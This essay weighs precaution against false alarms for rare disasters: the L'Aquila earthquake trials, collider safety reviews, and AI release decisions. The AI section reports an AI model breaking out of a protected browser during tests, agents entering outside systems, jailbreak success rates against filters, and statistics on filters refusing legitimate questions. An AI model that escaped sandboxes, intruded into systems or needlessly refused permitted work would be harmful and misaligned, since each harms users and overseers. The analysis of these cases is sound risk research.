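Small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy that an earthquake had largely destroyed in 1703, for months before April 2009. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who was not a seismologist, claimed that he could predict earthquakes from radon gas seeping from the ground. Seismologists have never found radon to be a reliable predictor. In late March he reportedly warned of a damaging earthquake near Sulmona, some 50 kilometres away, but no such earthquake occurred. The authorities reported him for spreading alarm and made him remove his findings from the internet.

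On 30 March a magnitude 4.1 tremor frightened the city. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of experts from the government's commission on major risks in L'Aquila for the next day. Investigators recorded a telephone call in which he described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public. At the meeting, which lasted about an hour, the experts said that nobody could predict earthquakes and that a large one was unlikely but could not be ruled out.

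Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, gave the public a more comforting message in a television interview before the meeting. He said that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a local red. His reasoning was wrong, because small tremors release very little of the energy that a large earthquake would. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1.

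Two more tremors shook the city, one late on 5 April and the other shortly after midnight. Many families had a custom of spending the night in a square or a car after a tremor. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some of the victims had stayed indoors that night because the officials had reassured them.

### What the courts found

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi found De Bernardinis and six experts who had attended the meeting guilty of manslaughter and causing injury. The experts were seismologists, a volcanologist and earthquake engineers. Billi sentenced each of the seven to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested, but none of them went to prison while they appealed. He accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake. He held that the defendants had a duty to assess the risk and inform the public,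 that their assessment was superficial, and that the resulting reassurance had led 29 of the victims to stay indoors. Many newspapers wrongly reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It found that they had not contradicted the science of the time and were not responsible for what De Bernardinis had told the public. It upheld his conviction but reduced his sentence to a suspended two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both results in November 2015. The only conviction that stood was therefore for an official's unfounded reassurance, not for failing to predict the earthquake or advising that a large one was unlikely.

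A criminal court is poorly suited to judging a missed catastrophe. This one had to decide, under a high standard of proof, what people who had died would have done if an official had spoken differently. The case also involved only a swarm of tremors that ended in disaster, while most swarms die away and nobody prosecutes an official whose reassurance turned out to be right. Judges who know the outcome can easily overestimate how dangerous the situation looked beforehand.

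The six-year sentences in the first verdict gave experts a strong reason to warn too often, much like the drug reviewers who expected trouble only over the drugs they approved. Italian law also punishes people who raise a false alarm, as the complaint against Giuliani shows, but with at most six months in jail. The physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the major risks commission the day after the verdict, saying its members could not work calmly under those conditions. In January 2013, after a moderate earthquake in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, officials warned of possible further shocks, and thousands of people spent a night outdoors. No large earthquake came that night. The officials may have had good reasons to warn, but if fear of prosecution makes such warnings frequent, people will eventually ignore them.

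The acquittals weakened that incentive, since an expert who honestly describes a small risk no longer has to fear prison if disaster follows. Giving an unfounded all-clear still carries legal risk, and it should. This error differs from setting the warning threshold too high because it can lead people to abandon precautions they would otherwise have taken.

Going outside was an easy precaution. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a destructive earthquake had a one in 1,000 chance of striking on a given night and would kill one resident in 250. Each person who slept outdoors would avoid a one in 250,000 chance of death. That would not justify emptying the city for weeks, and many people would not think it worth a cold night in a car. But for someone in a building ten times as likely to kill its occupants, the chance would be one in 25,000, and that person might well decide to go. Officials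 could have told residents, without predicting an earthquake, that the danger was small but higher than usual, and which kinds of buildings were most likely to collapse.

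## Particle colliders: a very small chance of a total loss

Residents of L'Aquila could sleep outdoors to avoid a small risk of being crushed in an earthquake, but nobody could opt out of a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth. Physicists have twice assessed whether a new collider might do that, and both times they concluded that the danger was negligible or nonexistent. Their critics mostly agreed that disaster was very unlikely, but questioned how small the chance of killing everyone must be to be acceptable, and whether any calculation can show that it is that small.

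### Strangelets on Long Island

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started up, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he brought up another hazard, a hypothetical particle called a strangelet. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the law professor Eric Johnson recounts that Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but that his comments still set off a surge of press inquiries.

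Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists think that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of this strange matter is called a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet would attract the positively charged nuclei around it and turn them into more strange matter. In the worst case, it would grow until it consumed the planet.

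Brookhaven asked Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and a fourth physicist to assess the danger. The revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, dismissed the black hole quickly, because even on a conservative estimate gravity in these collisions would be about 10^22 times weaker than the nuclear force. It spent longer on the strangelet, which could be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it could survive for a while, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump's stable form had a negative charge. Physicists have never found stable strange matter. Theory suggests that small lumps fall apart, that colliders are a poor way to make them, and that their charge is almost certainly positive.

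### What the Moon has survived

The physicists also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include some heavy nuclei, have been hitting planets, stars and one another for billions of years. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) summarises the argument that because these collisions mimic those in accelerators, the survival of the Moon is evidence that accelerators are safe.

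The argument works best against a third imagined disaster, in which a collision tips empty space into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened close enough for the effects to have reached us. RHIC would add about 200 billion. Jaffe and colleagues therefore put the chance of this disaster at no more than 2 in 10^36.

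Strangelets are harder to rule out in this way. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times, at energies like those of earlier colliders, without destroying the Moon. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at high speed and might break up before it stopped, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be almost at rest. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. The group used the number of supernovae astronomers see to calculate that RHIC had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth in its planned ten years.

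This bound may also fail if strangelets decay quickly, because those made in space would vanish before they reached a star, while one made at Brookhaven might last long enough to do harm. The physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, set out possible flaws in the astronomical bounds but noted that these flaws do not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues rest their case on those arguments.

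### Kent's expected deaths

A 2 in 100 million chance of death is about an American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that a risk may be trivial for each person but not for everyone together. He multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion.

| Evidence | Greatest chance of disaster in ten years | Greatest expected deaths |
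|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven physicists derived weaker bounds from the Moon, about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, and said that these left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent criticised it. The leader of the CERN group, Alvaro de Rujula, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people on Earth. But comparing expected losses requires that multiplication, and Kent argued that if people are averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is even worse than the expected loss suggests.

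These figures are upper bounds. The Moon's survival is consistent with zero risk, and Kent says the risk is zero if current theory is correct. The *p* in the threshold formula should be the best estimate from all the evidence, including the theory, so 120 is not the expected number of deaths from RHIC. Kent asked only whether the astronomical evidence would be reassuring enough without the theory, and his figures show that it would not.

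The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that the Brookhaven bounds describe a risk at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's lifetime. At that risk, the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. To rule out a risk with 95 percent confidence, the physicists would have needed a bound about three times as high, which would raise the last figure in the table to 180,000.

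### How small is small enough

Kent found that almost nobody had tried to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere or the oceans had exceeded three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up.

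Kent offered two ways to find a limit. One is to ask how many certain deaths would be acceptable from an experiment. He was sure that no government would have approved RHIC if it were going to kill exactly 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit at around ten or fewer. Ten expected deaths among six billion people corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 600 million that the experiment would kill everyone during its lifetime.

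His other method gives a far stricter limit. British radiation officials wanted the yearly risk from a nuclear waste site to be below one in a million, for an accident that might kill about five people. To be consistent, the limit for a disaster that would kill a billion times as many should be a billion times lower, or about 1 in 10^15 a year. Kent then counted future generations. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, the planet's destruction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives, and the limit would drop to 1 in 10^22 a year.

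A limit of ten expected deaths is more than 100,000 times as lenient as the limit based on nuclear waste, even before counting future generations. Kent derived the ten-death limit by asking what people would give up for the knowledge RHIC might produce, whereas the nuclear-waste limit ignores the experiment's benefits. He accepted that this might make his strictest limits unreasonable, since physics could one day save lives as well as endanger them.

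### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a limit of 1 in 600 million is hard to check, because people make mistakes more often than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster has found only the chance of disaster if her argument is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

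Suppose an expert calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about a hundred times what the expert calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The table shows how the answer changes with other guesses, for a population of eight billion.

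| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Total chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million | about 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 90 million | about 90 |

Ord and colleagues use the third row as their own example, and they have some evidence for the first column. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on it. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, American bomb designers expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 because they had ignored reactions in one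 form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The strangelet calculation based on supernovae takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole calculation has about a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to estimate.

There is almost no evidence for the second column, and the two guesses also depend on each other. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 11 percent of statistical results in two leading journals contained errors, but most were slips in rounding or copying. If "flawed" covers every slip, flaws are common but hardly ever conceal a catastrophe. If it covers only mistakes that would overturn the conclusion, flaws are rarer but more likely to conceal one. Combining the high error rate from the first definition with the high chance of disaster from the second exaggerates the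 risk.

Ord and colleagues could point to one real flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Even if planets often collapsed into strange matter, the few remaining observers would all live on planets that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion a year. Experts had missed the flaw, but it concealed no danger, as should be true of most flaws if the second column is small.

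### Black holes at CERN

*Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (Johnson, 2021) traces how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's much more powerful machine, changed more than once. In 1999 physicists had said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. Then William Unruh, who helped pioneer that theory, questioned it.

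In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if black holes made in a collider did not evaporate. Under some assumptions, they would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end before they could destroy it. Under others, they would grow dangerously fast, but then cosmic rays would also have made such black holes inside white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, and these black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

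Johnson goes a little too far in saying that CERN had by then stopped relying on evaporation. In CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected any black hole to evaporate before it reached the detector walls, but CERN now had a second argument in case that one failed. Ord and colleagues praise the use of several separate arguments, because all of them would have to be wrong for a disaster to happen.

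A second argument can greatly reduce expected deaths. If the example with 800 expected deaths had a second argument that was equally good and completely independent, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and expected deaths would fall to about nine. But if one in ten of the flaws in the first argument would also invalidate the second, expected deaths would be about 90. Kent warned about such shared flaws in the strangelet case, where the astronomical bounds depended on some of the same physics as the theoretical arguments.

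Ord and colleagues still thought CERN had not done enough. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without further argument. Yet a flaw in the safety argument would not by itself make black holes form, survive, and grow quickly, so a figure well below 0.15 percent seems reasonable. That figure is still a judgement about unknown physics, and 1,000 deaths is a generous allowance for an experiment.

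### Ruin and repetition

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would not calculate expected deaths for such a risk. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis when harm is local and people can recover from it. When harm could spread through a whole system and end it for good, which they call ruin, they would forbid the activity unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe.

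Their main reason is that small chances of ruin add up over time, as the yearly risk of a mistaken nuclear war does. Someone who takes a one in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined. De Rujula's group missed this when they wrote that their supernova bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that if the risk were as high as that bound allowed, the collider would probably destroy the Earth within that time.

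Repetition matters less for a single collider than this suggests, because the risks of its runs are not independent. If the laws of physics don't allow dangerous strangelets, no number of runs will produce one. The total chance of ruin therefore can't exceed the chance that the laws allow them. The argument from repetition is stronger for a civilisation that keeps taking up new technologies, each with its own unknowns. A thousand separate projects, each with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, would together carry a risk of nearly 10 percent. That is a good reason for governments to limit the total risk and hold each project to a small share of it.

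It does not require Taleb and colleagues' further claim that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever. Losing Kent's 10^17 future lives would be an enormous but finite loss. If the loss were infinite, every chance of ruin would be equally unacceptable, so a government that believed this would have no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin to a 50% chance. It could also be paralysed in the way Sunstein described, because cancelling an experiment might lead to ruin too, if the lost knowledge would have helped to stop an asteroid.

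Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified crops, which they would restrict severely, but not to nuclear power, whose possible harm they consider more limited and better understood. They argue that changes in nature are mostly small and local, while engineered ones can spread quickly through a connected world.

A defender of modified crops can accept the rule for ruin but deny that it applies to them. People can recover from even a disastrous harvest, so critics need to explain how a modified plant could end agriculture everywhere. Planting one variety across whole continents is dangerous, but farmers also do that with conventional seed, and the blight that devastated American corn in 1970 struck conventionally bred plants. Farmers can also stop sowing a bad variety, although they may not be able to recall genes that have spread to wild relatives. If a modified crop would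 prevent hunger, the rule gives that benefit no weight against any suspicion of global ruin, because hunger in one region counts only as local harm.

### Pascal's mugging

If a big enough disaster justifies precaution however improbable it is, anyone can block any activity by imagining such a disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story about an unarmed mugger who promises to repay his victim with an astronomically large reward, and promises more whenever the victim doubts him. Huw Price raises the objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), though he thinks it irrelevant to AI, where the claimed chances of disaster are far from tiny.

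Physicists defending the LHC used a version of it. One told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule chance the collider would make dragons that would eat us, since quantum mechanics gives almost everything some probability. Johnson replies that the same could be said of any activity. The LHC's critics, however, had named something that this particular machine might produce, according to published theory.

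Ord and colleagues make a similar reply to the complaint that their formula would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny chances cancel. This reply works for pencils and dragons, but it helps less when someone proposes a specific but far-fetched mechanism, because mechanisms come in all degrees of plausibility and a clever person can always think of another.

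Another reply is to ignore any risk smaller than one that nature already imposes. Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow an experiment if its yearly chance of causing human extinction was below that from a large asteroid, about one in a billion. Kent objected that everyone alive will die of something, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 extra people a year. The test also doesn't account for the combined risk of many experiments, so a hundred could each pass it and together be nearly a hundred times as dangerous as the asteroids.

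The mugger has to be able to raise the stakes without limit, and he can't if the loss is finite. A one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death, but if 10^17 future lives count equally, the same chance amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Meeting Kent's strictest limit would then be impossible in practice, because an argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed could satisfy it only if the yearly chance of disaster given a flaw were below 1 in 10^19, which nobody could know. Kent said that a policy would have to be reconsidered if it proved impossible to apply consistently.

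A tiny probability of catastrophe can justify a cheap precaution. Suppose society will spend $10 million to prevent one death. With 800 expected deaths, cancelling the LHC would be worth up to $8 billion, more than five times CERN's budget for 2019. With eight, it would be worth only $80 million, far too little to justify cancelling. Choosing between those figures involves guesswork, but an outside review that cost $5 million and removed a tenth of the risk, by finding a problem in time, would be worthwhile even at the lower figure.

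### When the experts have a stake

An outside review is hard to arrange because the people who understand a collider usually want it to run. About half the world's particle physicists work with CERN in some way, according to Johnson. He reports that five physicists in CERN's own theory division wrote the official assessment, though a later version no longer lists one of them in that division. One of the five, John Ellis, told *Physics World* in 2010 that such reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". CERN's chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small.

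Johnson thinks courts should be able to halt an experiment in such circumstances. He would not let them dismiss a case just because the calculated probability is tiny, since the calculation may be wrong, or decline to decide because the physics is hard. Nor would he let them stop every experiment that someone fears. Judges cannot check the physics, but they can examine the people and methods behind it. He suggests that they consider

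- how new and unsettled the theory is;
- how many assumptions and calculations the safety case needs;
- whether the scientists' culture encourages them to overlook danger;
- whether the assessors are independent;
- whether anyone has faked results.

Judges assess witnesses for bias every day, so most of this is familiar to them. Johnson would have them doubt CERN's assessment because insiders wrote it and the theory changed quickly, though he doesn't claim that the LHC is dangerous. He also thinks scientists will accept more risk than the public because they gain more from the experiment. As evidence, he notes that particle physicists announce a discovery only if chance would produce such a strong signal less than once in 3.5 million times, while the Brookhaven physicists were comfortable with a 1 in 10,000 upper bound on the chance of destroying the Earth. The comparison is unfair in one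 respect, because those physicists also had theoretical reasons to think the real risk was far lower. But it does show that the profession has a strict, agreed standard for false discoveries and none for catastrophes.

Johnson's test is weak in that almost any frontier experiment would do badly on it. Such experiments involve unsettled theory, and Johnson himself says that disinterested experts may not exist. His factors can show that an assessment deserves less trust, but they can't be used to calculate the probability of disaster, and he gives no rule for how much distrust should stop a project.

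A court could avoid part of this difficulty by ordering a delay instead of a ban. Ord and colleagues recommend dividing experts into two teams, one to assess the risk and the other to argue that the danger is real. Kent wants people with no stake in the experiment to take part. A judge could postpone the start until such a review was complete. If the alarm was false, physicists would lose some time, but they have recovered from a delay before. In 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 of the LHC's magnet units shortly after its launch and stopped the machine for about a year. They repaired it, and in 2012 they announced the discovery of the Higgs boson.

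## Releasing AI models: deciding when danger cannot be ruled out

No theory predicts what a new AI model will be able to do, whereas physicists could argue from theory that a collider was safe. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and computer code, then test whether each one could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network. The tests are often inconclusive, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

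### Testing for dangerous abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic sort their models into levels of danger and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High level and a Critical level. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Under Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a model at ASL-3 needs filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and enough security to keep sophisticated criminals from stealing it.

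OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company tested a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. Testers used a copy that would not refuse dangerous requests, compared its answers with those of scientists, and invited outside experts to try it. It scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but below the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while the previous model averaged 1.5. The outside experts thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, but they also found that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

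Such tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model that has seen the answers in training or can find them online will look more capable than it is. But OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because someone with better prompts or extra software might get better results from the model than the testers did.

### Two standards

Under a *show-danger* standard, a developer adds safeguards or holds a model back only if the evidence shows that the model is dangerous. Under a *rule-out* standard, the developer takes these precautions unless the evidence shows that the model is safe. If "shows" means a probability of 95 percent, the first standard requires precautions when the probability of danger is above 95 percent, and the second when it is above 5 percent. The standards agree when a model is clearly safe or clearly dangerous, but if the probability of danger is 30 percent,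 the developer would release the model as it is under the first standard and not under the second.

The threshold formula justifies acting at a 5 percent probability of danger if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and waiting for 95 percent if the reverse is true. Few people would defend the second ratio when the precaution is a filter and the danger is a biological attack, but a developer who treats "this model is harmless" as the null hypothesis can adopt it without noticing.

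The best threshold depends on how much the precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million, and a dangerous model without them would add a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from a dangerous model is $1 billion. If the safeguards would prevent half of that, or $500 million, they are worth adding when the model has more than a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. With these figures, a 5 percent threshold is too strict and a 95 percent threshold is far too lax.

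The calculation includes harm to everyone. If the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of that harm, the safeguards would save it at most $50 million and cost it $100 million. If it considered only its own interests, it would never add them, even to a model it knew to be dangerous.

### Whether GPT-2 was a false alarm

In February 2019, long before it had risk levels for its models, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable news stories. It said it would not yet publish the full version because people might use it for disinformation, spam and impersonation. It published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

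No well-known disaster followed, so the fear that GPT-2 itself was dangerous looks like a false alarm. Acting on that fear did fairly little harm. Researchers who wanted to study the full model had to wait nine months, and critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. But a premature release would have been permanent, because a developer can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once people have downloaded them. By releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI could look for misuse before it released the full model.

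The delay also protected people less than it seemed to. In August 2019, two computer science graduates published a model the same size as GPT-2 that they had built themselves. If GPT-2 had been dangerous, withholding it would have postponed the harm by about six months.

### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model had not needed them, but that it expected future models to come closer to the threshold for requiring them. Anthropic's rules set a rule-out standard, requiring the stronger safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold or that the company has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside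 Opus 4, at ASL-2.

The safeguards for Opus 4 required what Anthropic called moderate extra computing, and the company admitted that its filters might occasionally block legitimate questions. It also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic can remove the safeguards if it later decides that Opus 4 is below the threshold, but it could not recover stolen weights. The company also expected to need the same protections for later models, so it would have had some of the expense later anyway.

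Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. A developer that waits for a dramatic result could therefore miss the crossing. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who was not sure the model was dangerous but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such safeguards. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to GPT-5 in August 2025.

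Outsiders can't easily tell how much protection such a rating brings. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the release, argues that OpenAI's standard for High security is too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove a claim to have met it.

### A trial that could easily miss

One experiment offers some evidence on whether the precautions of 2025 were false alarms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners do laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants could use models from three companies, including Claude Opus 4 and, from 7 August, GPT-5. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

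The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

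Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, which might suggest that the models were safe and the safeguards unnecessary.

But the trial had little chance of finding a difference. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 to pass the researchers' test, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. If AI really doubled a novice's chance of success, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial with groups of 76 and 77 would detect the doubling only about 29 percent of the time. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered and estimate a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a slightly smaller effect. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They would have needed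 at least 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

The researchers' 95 percent confidence interval is more informative than the lack of significance. It ranges from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If a doubling would be dangerous, a developer who had seen this trial could release the models without safeguards under the show-danger standard but not under the rule-out standard.

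Other results in the paper tentatively suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 69 percent kept their cells alive through the required stages, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

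The trial is evidence against the most alarming possibilities, because dozens of people in the AI group would have finished if AI had made novices ten times as successful. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models and their users keep improving. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. Developers are likely to be deciding whether to release the next generation of models by the time a careful trial of the current one is finished.

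### What harmless users lose

If the filters were unnecessary, they blocked legitimate questions without making anyone safer. ChatGPT agent had two filters, one to pick out conversations about biology and another to identify the dangerous ones. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the second filter caught 84 percent of the dangerous conversations, but 35 percent of its alarms were false. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch more dangerous exchanges even if that meant sometimes blocking safe ones.

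Those figures overstate how often ordinary users run into false alarms, because the examples were borderline cases and known tricks for evading filters. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that an early version of the filters later used for Opus 4 refused an extra 0.38 percent of requests in normal traffic and needed 23.7 percent more computing. A version they reported in January 2026 refused only 0.05 percent.

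Suppose one request in a million comes from someone who could use the answer to build a weapon, and the newer filter catches it. The filter then needlessly refuses about 500 people for each dangerous request it stops. It is worth having if helping the would-be attacker is more than 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless question. That is very likely true, since most refusals waste a few minutes.

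An average of 0.05 percent can hide a much higher rate among biologists and chemists, some of whom work on vaccines. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent. If the vetting works, it reduces false alarms without adding many misses, because the company has evidence about the person as well as the question.

### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI acted on preliminary results from the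 previous few days, pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays and extra computing that the company's precautions required that summer. OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Monitoring the models took roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models themselves used. OpenAI would have taken some of these precautions even without the doubts about Astra, because AI agents from several developers had got into outside organisations' systems during safety tests in 2026, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts.

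OpenAI also adopted a rule-out standard for individual alarms. If a monitor detects that a model has probably broken through an important security barrier, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is sensible for a training run, which can resume the next day, but not for missile crews, because acting on their alarm might start a war.

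On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws during training, the company built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on the second test than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer running the browser.

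So the August warning was correct by OpenAI's definition, and the company would have lost 25 days if it had waited for confirmation before acting. One correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings will be false. OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided whether the model had passed, so outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust.

OpenAI decided to offer Astra to the public but initially limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Everyone else would face stricter filters, which the company warned might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

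False alarms in cybersecurity can leave systems open to attack, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers to find flaws and repair them. If a filter stops a hospital's security staff from examining their own software, a criminal may find the flaw first. OpenAI planned to widen defenders' access after the first tests, but until then either too much caution or too little could lead to successful attacks.

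The safeguards can also miss dangerous requests. When testers used known tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, up from 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitors to stop the attempts that get past the model's own training. According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September over safety concerns.

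### Pausing before there is a model to test

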